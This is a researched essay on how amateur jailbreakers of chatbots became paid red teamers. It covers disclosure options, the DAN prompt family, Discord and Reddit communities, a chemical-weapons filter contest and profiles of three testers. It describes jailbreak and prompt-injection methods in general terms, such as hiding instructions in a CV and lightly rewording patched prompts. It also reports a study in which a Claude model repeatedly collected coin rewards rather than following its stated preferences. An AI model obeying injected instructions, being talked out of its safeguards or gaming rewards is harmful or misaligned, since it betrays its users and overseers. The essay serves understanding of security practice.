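# From hobbyist jailbreakers to paid AI security specialists

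## What jailbreakers do, and what changes when they are paid

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting jailbreaks on Reddit and Twitter (now X), and amateurs have worked on them together there and on Discord ever since. Some of these people now earn money from the same skill as staff of AI companies, contractors, prize winners or employees of startups. Computer hackers went through a similar change in the 1990s. Members of informal underground groups, which traded techniques under pseudonyms and often outside the law, became consultants and employees, and other hackers accused them of selling out.

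### Talking a model out of its rules

Halden, a fictional company, runs a tutoring chatbot for schools and has set it to refuse to write homework. If a pupil asks for an essay on the French Revolution, the chatbot declines and offers to look over an outline instead. If wording the request differently gets the chatbot to write the essay, that wording is a jailbreak. If the same way of wording requests also works for most of the other things the chatbot refuses, it is a universal jailbreak.

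A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, builds its answer by predicting one small piece of text after another. Developers train it to refuse largely by having people rate its answers and steering it towards the ones they rated well. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but no fixed barrier. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), drawing on earlier research, traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in that training. First, the model's ability to carry out a task can conflict with the rule that it should decline. Second, the safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do, so a request can call for a skill the model has but hasn't been trained to withhold.

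Developers add filters and monitoring to the training, and the three together make up a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before, though still at a relatively high rate. It also explains that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers keep looking for new openings and developers keep closing them. A working jailbreak is therefore worth money to the vendor, the company that makes the product and can repair it, because the vendor can use it in the next round of training.

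Most earlier attacks on computers took specialist knowledge. A jailbreaker types ordinary sentences, and anyone who can read the reply can tell whether the attack worked. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, and called this the first time that hacking had required no particular computing knowledge. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, game designers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The group was fairly well educated, with eight holding doctorates and only two giving high school as their highest education. Practice also seems to help. In a separate study of 92 users, summarised by Inie and colleagues, people without technical training could jailbreak models effectively, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking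 higher tended to do better.

Professional researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often said they entered the field because they had watched amateur users get round safeguards and post the conversations online.

### Red teaming and prompt injection

Companies that want this work done usually call it red teaming, which means attacking a system, usually with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s to play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for much the same purpose.

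AI red-teaming is a looser practice. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works, of which 190 described automated attacks and 38 used human testers. The testers ranged from lay participants and crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners. Some organisers offered fixed pay or prize money, and others appealed to testers' wish to make AI safer.

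Definitions of red teaming differ on whether testers must share what they find, which matters once testers are paid. Inie and colleagues define red teamers as people who provoke forbidden output and show it to peers "for the benefit of model development and public knowledge". This definition partly reflects their sample, since they recruited people who were already posting in public. Feffer and colleagues later defined red teaming as adversarial probing that surfaces harms, without specifying who gets to see them. A tester who signs a secrecy agreement is clearly a red teamer by this later definition, but may not be if red teaming requires sharing.

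Jailbreaking is also different from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system may comply because a language model does not inherently distinguish between instructions it should follow and data it should only read.

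Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained in a March 2024 post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, that people kept confusing the two. A jailbreak attacks the safety measures in a model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on the model, such as an assistant with access to private email. Willison thought that prompt injection was far more serious and that the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. Willison knew of no real crime that had depended on a jailbreak.

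That judgement is now out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers strengthened their safeguards as a precaution in 2025, either because new models had triggered early warnings or because the developers could not rule out that the models had crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A universal jailbreak for such a model could put much more at risk than its maker's reputation, so vendors have a better reason than they had in 2022 to want one kept quiet.

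### Five ways to handle a flaw

A person who finds a flaw can keep it secret. Of the hackers surveyed for Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026*, 65% had at some point chosen not to disclose a vulnerability because they saw no clear way to report it. Bugcrowd runs reporting programmes, so the finding suits its business, but it suggests that hackers often stay silent for lack of a clear reporting route rather than out of greed or malice. In the same survey, 85% thought reporting a critical flaw was more important than making money from it.

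Full disclosure means publishing the complete details of a flaw for everyone, with or without the vendor's agreement. Hackers and vendors fought over the practice through the 1990s. Its defenders think it forces vendors to act on flaws that attackers may already know, according to TechTarget's *Unethical vulnerability disclosures 'a disgrace to our field'*. Critics answer that it starts a race between the vendor and malicious hackers, which puts the public at risk. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, some opponents likened the pressure on vendors to extortion.

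Coordinated disclosure, called "responsible disclosure" in older texts, means reporting a flaw to the vendor first and publishing it later, on agreed terms or after a deadline. TechTarget gives 60 days as an example of a deadline. Many vendors encourage coordinated disclosure with a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

A finder can also sell to someone other than the vendor. The sale is usually of an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw. *ISOC Presentation 20121016* (2012), the slides of a talk, describes markets for exploits where sellers could stay anonymous, which made selling legally safer, and where buyers did not necessarily tell the vendor. This evidence is thin, since it is more than a decade old and about ordinary software. It explains why a finder might want to sell, but it doesn't show what anyone would pay for a jailbreak.

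Lastly, the finder can report to the vendor under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder from telling others what they found or saw.

Suppose that Ines, a hospital receptionist, finds a universal jailbreak for Halden's tutoring chatbot on 1 March. What happens next depends on the route.

| What Ines does | What Halden learns | What everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
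| Keeps it | Nothing, unless its own monitoring picks up the conversations | Nothing, until another person finds the same wording |
| Publishes in full | Everything, on 1 March | Everything, on 1 March, pupils with essays due included |
| Tells Halden first, with a 60-day deadline | Everything, on 1 March | Everything, on 30 April, whether or not Halden has a fix |
| Sells it on 5 March to an essay-writing service | Nothing, until the buyer's use of it shows | The buyer learns everything on 5 March; other people may never hear of it |
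| Reports it under an NDA | Everything, on 1 March | Whatever Halden decides to say, whenever it decides to say it |

Outsiders can't tell coordinated disclosure from the NDA until 30 April, when Ines either posts the wording or stays silent. Halden could pay a bounty under either arrangement, but would let Ines publish only under coordinated disclosure. Taking money and giving up the right to publish are therefore separate terms, though people who argue about paid jailbreakers often treat them as one.

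Ines could also publish only part of the result, posting a screenshot of a finished essay but not the wording that produced it. Readers would learn that Halden's refusals can fail, which matters to a school deciding whether to buy the product, but other testers could not check the claim or build on it.

The deadline works less well for AI than for ordinary software. In ordinary software, a small change to the code often fixes the flaw, and publishing the details does limited damage once users have installed the change. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and suggest longer timelines and more coordination before anyone publishes. Halden might train its chatbot to resist Ines's exact wording by 30 April and still leave it vulnerable to similar wording. A vendor can fairly argue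 from this that the details should stay private for longer, but schools could argue about as fairly that if the weakness is going to last, the people relying on the product have more need to know about it.

### Hats, and the charge of selling out

Among hackers, white hats work with permission, black hats break in without it, and grey hats fall in between. *The Hacker's Aegis*, by Bambauer and Day, traces the terms to movie Westerns and sorts people mainly by motive, so that a black hat is someone out for money or mischief. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, treats the hat as a sign of how far a hacker was willing to work inside or outside the law. The labels also served as publicity. In the announcement of *Security by Spectacle*, a Berkman Klein Center talk, Coleman describes how a select group of hackers won legitimacy partly by courting journalists and popularising new terms.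 Judged by permission, most hobbyist jailbreakers are grey hats, because they have an ordinary user's account but nobody asked them to attack anything.

Hackers who take paid security work have long drawn contempt. In the *true hacker apostasy* thread on the Full Disclosure mailing list (2002), one contributor wrote that the "ethical hackers" on corporate payrolls were mostly not hackers at all, and quoted another poster as saying "you either hack, or you don't." Evidence can't settle who deserves to be called a hacker. But people who talk of selling out usually also mean something more specific, and three of the things they mean can be tested.

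One concern is that paid jailbreakers lose independence, because the payer can pick the target, put subjects off limits and see the results first. The payer may also influence the findings without meaning to. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, changing only the written instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they spelled out definitions of harm. The attackers were AI models, so the numbers do not carry over to people, but whoever writes a human tester's instructions probably has some influence over what the tester finds. NCC Group's *Ethics in Professional Hacking* (2018) is more hopeful, and argues that shared ethics would let hackers work in companies without compromising their principles. NCC Group is a security consultancy, so it has an obvious interest in that being true. A paid tester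 who kept criticising the payer in public, or who turned work down, would be better evidence that testers can stay independent.

Another possible change is that the finder stops publishing. This is the easiest to check, because posts and papers carry dates. Bambauer and Day cite a 2005 news report about a researcher who quit the security company ISS in order to give details of flaws in Cisco's products. Evidently, an employer's terms can be strict enough that a researcher has to resign to publish. A drop in output proves little on its own, though, because unpaid hobbyists also lose interest and stop.

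Another complaint is that the finder profits privately from knowledge a community made together. Inie and colleagues offer some support for this. They describe early jailbreaking as a team effort in which people borrowed and adapted each other's prompts, and one interviewee, who had written a popular kind of round-up post, was anxious to explain that most of the examples in it were other people's. But anyone who posts a technique in public has let everybody use it, and model developers were already using the best-known collections as a resource. A hobbyist who takes a salary from a developer arguably recovers some of that value, though only for one person. Whether the complaint is fair depends largely on whether the others got credit and whether they later received anything in return, such as tools, write-ups or introductions to paid work.

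These complaints can come apart. Somebody might publish as freely as ever while living off other people's tricks, or keep every secret in the contract and still tell the client unwelcome things. To judge a particular person or group, one needs to know:

- What had they shared openly before the money came? Without this there is nothing to compare the later record with.
- Who paid? A vendor testing its own product wants different things from a prize sponsor, a customer or an investor.
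- On what terms? The ones that matter most are who chose the targets, what the tester could not say, and for how long. They are often the hardest to find out, because a secrecy agreement may cover its own contents.
- What did they publish afterwards, and was it the full method, the bare fact of a flaw, or nothing?
- What did critics say, and how did the people they criticised answer?

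## The jailbreak communities on Reddit, Discord and X

In the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the people who jailbroke it in public were few enough to know one another. One of the 28 jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed that winter said the active core was at most a dozen people on Twitter. They also met in group chats, which the interviewee compared to improvised theatre. A larger and more anonymous crowd gathered on Reddit. Others used Discord, a chat service made up of separate communities called servers, many of which require an invitation link to join. By April 2023, Fortune (2023) was describing jailbreakers as a small but growing group of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

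### Making a name on Twitter

Inie and colleagues started with the people who posted most in the busiest Slack, Discord and Twitter groups, and asked each of them for further names. This was sensible for a small scene, but it favours people who already had a reputation and were willing to talk. They approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. The method probably doesn't fully explain the gender imbalance. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, counted 168 men and 60 women who had jailbroken a chatbot. Women made up 26% of the jailbreakers but 42.2% of the whole sample.

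Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about the technology. One wanted to show people that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have it under control. Another wanted developers to know that some applications were unsafe to build while prompt injection had no fix. None said they wanted to do harm, though Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell an interviewer about anything illegal. Ordinary users seem to have simpler reasons. The common ones in the 2025 survey were exploring boundaries, entertainment, and getting information the chatbot had refused to give.

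Paid work was already part of the scene. Some interviewees belonged to company red teams, and the group's employers included Microsoft, Google and the AI companies Scale AI and Robust Intelligence. Some hobbyists also hoped to make money from the start. One interviewee, who had dropped out of community college, admitted to a "banal" motive: "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

Twitter was the obvious place to get noticed. One interviewee asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Many said a good post earned social credit, but it was hard to track who had invented what. Most interviewees had no orderly record of their own prompts, and the community's knowledge was scattered in screenshots across the internet.

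Professionals drew on the same posts. One company's red team began with an academic method for attacking machine learning systems, then started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for six months. Amateurs, however, could not read the professional red teamers' own Slack group, which was open by invitation to people from any employer.

### DAN and the spread of shared prompts

The most widely copied early jailbreak was DAN, short for "do anything now", a family of prompts named after the unrestricted character they described. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced it to a post of 8 January 2023 on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. DAN may be older, because the researchers mostly collected posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks and laid out in a standard format.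 The original DAN prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept fixing the weaknesses they exploited.

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of these, 425 came from three Reddit forums, 469 from six Discord servers, 509 from three websites and two from existing datasets. The researchers did not search Twitter itself, so their numbers leave out much of what Inie's interviewees were doing.

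Very few people shared jailbreaks over a long period. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. Only 28 shared them over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Most members of these large communities were an audience. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time, but all the jailbreaks that the researchers collected from it came from 183 accounts, a little over 1% of the membership.

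The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similarly worded prompts, sorted by computer, rather than groups of people. Roughly nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, shared on average by two accounts over 42 days. The larger groups were shared on average by 24 accounts over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger groups lasted longer because people copied and adapted prompts that worked, while most others disappeared soon after someone posted them.

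A prompt usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, on average 23 days after its first appearance. For most of 2023, members of the public who waited a few weeks could therefore read much of what the hobbyists had found. Some sites mainly listed prompts, such as Jailbreak Chat, which let visitors vote on them and stopped updating after May 2023. On other sites, some users packaged a prompt with a model so that visitors could use the pair as a ready-made service. From September 2023, websites contributed more than 75% of new jailbreak prompts, and Reddit and Discord served more to promote what was on the websites.

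### Prompts that Discord members kept to themselves

One family of prompts spread far more slowly. It began on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments under these prompts in which members asked others not to post them on public platforms, to avoid detection.

This is one family out of 131, and the researchers did not try to find out who the members were or what they did for a living. But it shows that jailbreakers could hide prompts from outsiders for months without an NDA. OpenAI was worse off than under an NDA, because it did not learn of the prompts either. A paid jailbreaker who stops publishing may therefore have come from a community that already kept some prompts secret.

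Members had good reason to expect a prompt to stop working once it was publicized. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest families on a version of ChatGPT from early 2023. The model answered forbidden questions 68.5% of the time with a jailbreak and 41% of the time without one. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. Light edits could still get around the update, raising the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%.

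Discord remains an important source of new jailbreaks. *PromptTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks across several platforms, found that 42.9% appeared first on Discord. It attributes this to live conversation and light moderation, which let people refine attacks quickly. Most of the attacks failed against the models in the study. The success rate was 2.8% for attacks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub, a site for sharing code.

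*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the share of posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum with jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% in March 2023 to 0.4% by the end of the period it covered. This is more likely because ordinary users filled the forum and jailbreakers gathered in their own communities than because fewer people were jailbreaking. Other subjects that interest early users also shrank, such as predictions about future AI, which fell from 5.6% of posts to 1.7%. Meanwhile, r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew from about 13,500 members to more than 229,000.

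### BASI and the scraping claim

The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator founded BASI, the largest of the Discord servers for which figures are available. VentureBeat (2024) dates it to May 2023. That may be too early, since Pliny claimed in the same May 2024 interview to have been jailbreaking for only about nine months. By Pliny's account, the first members were a handful of Twitter friends who had noticed some early posts. They invented red-teaming games for each other and competed to extract the hidden instructions from customised versions of ChatGPT.

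In December 2025 one of the organisers put the server's membership at about 40,000 in the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). In May 2026 Discord's public directory listed 53,388 members, 7,132 of them online. It is hard to say how many of them make anything. When a podcast host asked whether people were just sitting there reading, the organiser called it a very good question and changed the subject to the companies that were watching the server.

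BASI works partly as a school. Its organisers say that people have come back to thank them because they learned jailbreaking there. They also hold competitions and small giveaways. Companies can partner with BASI only if everything produced is open source. Other servers have different purposes. Kai Greshake, a security engineer who co-wrote the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, founded the more technical Adversarial Alignment Lab. Gray Swan Arena, which had 13,908 members in May 2026, is built around prize competitions.

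The organisers also say that outsiders profit from BASI without asking. According to one of them, several AI security startups founded in the past two or three years "actively scrape that server", automatically copying its messages to build filters and other products. The organiser seemed more amused than angry. If the claim is true, companies can profit from knowledge the community shares without taking part in it.

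The claim about BASI is plausible, but it rests on the organisers' word, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The organiser named no startup and had an interest in showing how valuable the server was. Pillar Security, an AI security company, has published a list of jailbreaking communities to follow, including r/ChatGPTJailbreak and Greshake's server. So at least one AI security company evidently watches these communities, but that does not show that it scrapes them. Shen and colleagues collected every post from the prompt-sharing channels of six Discord servers, so collection on this scale is practical. The company red team that turned to Twitter for its methods is a documented case of professionals building on what amateurs posted.

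Even so, it points to a weakness in the server's rule, which makes companies publish the results only if they openly ask for a partnership. A company that quietly copies the messages doesn't have to publish the results. An organiser could close the server to strangers, but that would also shut out the beginners the server is meant to teach.

### Reddit bans r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology blog, reported that visitors saw only a notice that the community had violated Rule 8, and that a user on X complained that there had been no warning. According to PiunikaWeb, Rule 8 usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Reddit says that its own administrators enforce platform-wide rules such as this one, while moderators enforce the rules of each community, so the ban was a company decision rather than the result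 of a dispute among moderators.

The stated reason is puzzling, because it isn't obvious how members interfered with Reddit by trying to get around the safeguards of other companies' chatbots. PiunikaWeb reports speculation that the prompts might disrupt Reddit's data-sharing agreements with companies such as OpenAI, but offers no evidence.

*Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), written by eight US senators and published by Senator Schiff's office, concerns sexualised AI images of people who did not consent to them. It cites a press report about a Reddit community "dedicated to evading AI safety measures", where a user asked for a photograph of a woman in a sari to be altered so that she appeared to wear a bikini. Another user promptly made the picture and shared it. Reddit later removed the community for policy violations.

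The senators did not name the community. The description fits r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and the letter is dated 13 January 2026, less than four weeks after the ban. But even if it is the same forum, the senators did not say that Reddit removed it because of the photograph. Reddit may have had other complaints, or may have acted on a pattern of conduct that included the photograph. Reddit gave only a rule number for a ban that shut 229,000 people out of the forum, and could reasonably be expected to explain more.

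According to PiunikaWeb, some members moved to Discord and others took their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove them. BASI's membership grew by roughly 13,000 between the podcast in December 2025 and the directory listing in May 2026. An influx from Reddit could explain this growth, but even if all the new members came from the banned forum, they would be only about 6% of its membership. Most of the rest may have been readers who did not move to another community.

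Reddit's ban was meant to enforce its rules, but it may also have made it harder for vendors, researchers and journalists to see what jailbreakers are doing. Anyone could find a Reddit thread and read the replies without joining, while Discord conversations take place inside servers. In at least one case, Discord members had asked each other to keep prompts from spreading.

X was tightening its rules at about the same time. New terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, prohibited jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection that aimed to override safety controls, and users who broke them could lose their accounts. It is unclear from PiunikaWeb's report whether this covers only attacks on Grok, X's own AI model, or also posts about jailbreaking other companies' models. The distinction matters a lot to people who made their names on the site. Discord, at least publicly,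 was more accepting. In May 2026 its directory listed BASI under education, alongside a server for people learning to program in Python.

### The case against open collections, and the members' answer

People who want to hurt somebody can read an open collection of jailbreak prompts as easily as a vendor can, and they can paste a prompt they could never have devised. Shen and colleagues noted in 2023 that jailbreak prompts were increasingly turning up in underground malicious services built on public models. Prompts can also stay online for a long time. The earliest of the five most effective ones in their study had been up for more than 240 days.

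Hardly anybody seems to have raised this objection with the jailbreakers themselves in the first winter. Only one of Inie's interviewees recalled any negative feedback. It came from someone who said that publicity was turning jailbreaks into a new passion and wished the interviewee had never written the post.

Members usually answer that they are helping. Pliny told VentureBeat that publishing jailbreak techniques was a public service and that finding holes responsibly was the best chance of closing them before they got out of hand. OpenAI's November 2023 update partly supports this, since it disabled most of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tried. But in the same interview Pliny said that, to Pliny's knowledge, none of Pliny's jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and called safeguards a relatively fruitless endeavour. The two positions are hard to reconcile fully, because if changing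 a few words is enough to revive a jailbreak, publishing it gives everyone a lasting method and leads only to a temporary fix.

A second answer is that safeguards hardly slow down serious criminals, because an experienced attacker will quickly switch to another model. Pliny argued this on the Latent Space podcast, and in 2023 it was largely true for the questions researchers were asking. Dolly, an open model from Databricks, answered forbidden questions 85.7% of the time without any jailbreak. The argument is weaker when the best-protected models can do dangerous things that unprotected ones can't, a situation several developers were guarding against by 2025. It also applies less to casual users, who may not bother to look for another model.

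Jailbreakers who mainly want to show that safeguards fail could post a screenshot with the dangerous parts removed and send the full prompt privately to the vendor and other testers.

The best argument for publishing jailbreaks is that private reports may be ignored. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, Databricks and three other organisations, but only LMSYS had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper. A hobbyist without a university affiliation had little reason to expect a better response. The researchers committed to sharing their code and an anonymised dataset because they thought raising awareness of the problem mattered more than the risk of misuse.

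The danger of the hobbyists' prompts is also disputed. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined more than two million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. It also found that toxic answers had become less common over time. The study concludes that defences are improving faster than amateur attacks, and that academic papers may be the greater hazard because they could introduce new attacks that spread quickly. These findings are somewhat reassuring about open forums, but complexity is an imperfect measure of danger because a simple request can still get a harmful answer.

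Making the altered photograph of the woman in the sari, for example, did not require a sophisticated attack on a powerful model, and fixing the flaw later would not take the picture out of circulation. When VentureBeat asked about deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, Pliny replied that such images raise the question of whether the person who writes the prompt, the company that makes the model, or the model itself is responsible, but did not list the person who published the method.

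## Three hobbyists who took paid work

Alex Albert, Valen Tagliabue and Joey Melo all broke AI models in their spare time before doing related work for pay. Albert ran a public collection of jailbreaks, Tagliabue did well in competitions, and Melo won a contest held by a startup that then hired him. The word "hobbyist" fits Albert, who was a student, better than Melo, who already attacked computer systems for a living, with their owners' permission, and was an amateur only in AI.

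### Alex Albert and Jailbreak Chat

Albert was studying computer science at the University of Washington when he built Jailbreak Chat in early 2023. He had spent the previous summer playing with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and found Reddit's jailbreak forums after ChatGPT came out. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, a podcast episode recorded in April 2023, he said the forums were disorganised and people had to hunt through old posts for prompts that still worked. So he scraped jailbreaks from Reddit and other sites, added his own, and put them in one place. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that he was also writing a newsletter, The Prompt Report, with several thousand followers.

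Albert let visitors vote on prompts, and he also tested them. He ran each prompt against about 50 questions, from requests for a swear word to requests for help with killing people, and used GPT-3.5 to mark whether each answer was offensive. The share of offensive answers became the prompt's "jailbreak score". This was a fairly crude measure, since an answer can be offensive without helping a criminal. Albert noticed that jailbroken answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, usually lacked detail. But the score gave strangers a way to compare prompts that they would not have had on Reddit.

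Albert published his methods but kept the worst results to himself. He posted a jailbreak only after it had worked on his most extreme questions, but he showed the public a milder example, such as a plan for turning everybody into paperclips. Some of his followers replied that they could easily get the paperclip answer without his help. His approach spared readers some unpleasant text, but it also gave anyone who wanted that text a tested way to get it.

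The phrase "public service" comes from the title of the podcast episode. Albert's main reason for jailbreaking was that it was fun. He also thought OpenAI's training was narrowing what its models could do, and he wanted to push back. And he hoped someone with the means to do proper research would see his posts and develop the ideas further. He did not object to firm limits on the most serious requests, such as help with killing people or making illegal drugs. This is hard to reconcile with his collection of prompts, which he had picked partly because they got past such limits.

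The criticism at the time was mild. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a non-profit research group, told Metz that most of what jailbreakers were doing looked like playful hacking, though people could use the same methods in less playful ways. Burrell saw Albert as part of a tradition going back to the people who hacked telephone systems in the 1950s.

OpenAI seemed unsure whether to treat jailbreakers as helpers or as a nuisance. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it could also suspend or ban users who kept asking for forbidden material. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red teamers. When OpenAI announced a bug bounty, Albert complained on The Cognitive Revolution that jailbreaks were first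 on the list of things it would not pay for, and he wondered whether the programme was lip service. He also said he knew for a fact that OpenAI was looking at his site and using its ideas.

In the same interview, Albert said that GPT-4 was by far the hardest model to jailbreak, and that he had been a little shocked by how specific some answers were from Claude, Anthropic's model. The host, Nathan Labenz, who had red-teamed GPT-4 before its release, offered to put him in touch with people at Anthropic. On 30 June 2023 Albert announced that he had started work at Anthropic, a competitor of GPT-4's developer, OpenAI. It is unclear whether Labenz's offer led to the job, but the timing makes it plausible.

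In *Anthropic's first prompt engineer*, Albert (2023) gave his new title as resident prompt engineer. Prompt engineers work out how to word instructions so that a model does a task well. Anthropic therefore probably hired him for a broader skill than jailbreaking. He later led the company's work with outside developers.

Jailbreak Chat had already stopped updating by the time Albert announced the job. In his post, he promised to continue the newsletter in a different form, with prompt engineering news and things he learned, but he did not mention the site or suggest that he would keep publishing jailbreaks. Anthropic may have asked him to stop, or he may have thought that an employee of one AI company should not publish attacks on the others. But he had also graduated, changed his career plans and moved house twice in the previous two months, which is enough to explain why he neglected the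 site.

After Albert left, the public probably missed out on few new jailbreaks, because other people kept posting them. Losing his free testing mattered more, because a list of prompts soon goes out of date unless somebody keeps checking which of them work.

Albert clearly profited to some extent from other people's work, since the site that made his name included many prompts he had copied from Reddit. But he gave everyone free access to the site. He also told the podcast that he had asked another jailbreaker's permission before developing that person's idea into a more general method, and he credited the person by name. This was fairly careful by the standards of a community that could rarely tell who had invented what.

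### Valen Tagliabue

Tagliabue trained in psychology and started red teaming in 2023, when he entered HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking language models. HackAPrompt now advertises him as its first-place winner, with a prize of more than $5,000. Sander Schulhoff, who founded the competition, describes him in *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass* as "part of the winning team", so he probably shared the win. Tagliabue also co-wrote the publicly available paper about the competition with nine others (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023). The paper won an award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

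His best-known result came in February 2025, when Anthropic let anybody attack a version of Claude for one week. The model was protected by filters Anthropic had built to block harmful questions and answers. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody managed all eight in the first five days. Tagliabue was the first to do it, winning $10,000. A team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, won $20,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

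HackAPrompt gives a more generous account, crediting Tagliabue with first place and more than $23,000 from Anthropic's contest. He may have received a further payment that Anthropic did not list. But HackAPrompt benefits if the winnings look large, because it presents his profile under a heading about launching a career in AI red teaming. Anthropic's figure is safer to use because Anthropic paid the prizes.

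After the contest, Anthropic published the winners' names, the number of attempts and a short list of the general approaches that had worked best. Its account left out the winning prompts, and there was a strong case for doing so because the subject was chemical weapons. Readers still learned that the filters had failed and roughly how much effort it had taken to beat them, which is more than a vendor has to admit. But outside researchers could not use the account to check whether Anthropic had since fixed the weaknesses.

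According to HackAPrompt, Tagliabue now works full-time as a red-teaming researcher for "the leading AI labs". HackAPrompt does not name the labs or say what they let him publish, so it is hard to tell who picks his targets or whether he could write about a jailbreak that a lab had ignored.

He still shares some of what he knows. In July 2025 he was a guest speaker on Schulhoff's four-week course in AI red teaming, which cost $1,495 and took up to 150 students. Two years earlier, a beginner could have learned from the amateurs on Twitter or Discord for free. The course presumably offered better teaching, but only to people who could afford it or whose employers would pay.

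He has also published research on how to measure an AI model's welfare, if it has any. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked three Claude models, in 300 separate requests each, what they would most like to talk about. They then built a virtual house with four rooms. One room held letters on the model's favourite subjects, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The models could move around and read what they liked. In some runs, they had to pay coins for certain choices or earned coins for them.

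The models' choices generally matched their stated preferences, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. Coin rewards could disrupt this pattern. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 coins by repeatedly returning to the room full of criticism, which offered the most coins, long after it had stopped reading the letters.

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave the models a 42-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure human wellbeing. Changes that should not have mattered, such as adding flower emojis, changed the scores a lot. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 178 points with the plain questions and between 194 and 204 with the altered ones. Tagliabue and Dung concluded that they could not be sure they were measuring welfare.

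The study shows that Tagliabue still publishes. He and Dung released their code, prompts and data, and their account is often unflattering to Anthropic's products. For example, they report that Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty left, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 spent nearly all of some runs collecting coins. Someone afraid of offending Anthropic might have left these details out.

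But this is weak evidence that he is free to publish jailbreaks. A lab has much less reason to worry about a paper on which letters a model prefers than about a working attack on its filters. Tagliabue also did the research as a fellow of the Future Impact Group, with a philosopher at a German university, so it may have been unrelated to his contracts. A long list of publications could also make it harder to notice that a tester is silent about other parts of his work.

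### Joey Melo, Pangea and CrowdStrike

Melo was a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems and report the results. He had worked for the security firms Bulletproof and Packetlabs, and taught himself about AI on the side. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* traces his interest in hacking to childhood, when he altered the settings of the video game Counter-Strike to change how fast characters moved and what colours they wore.

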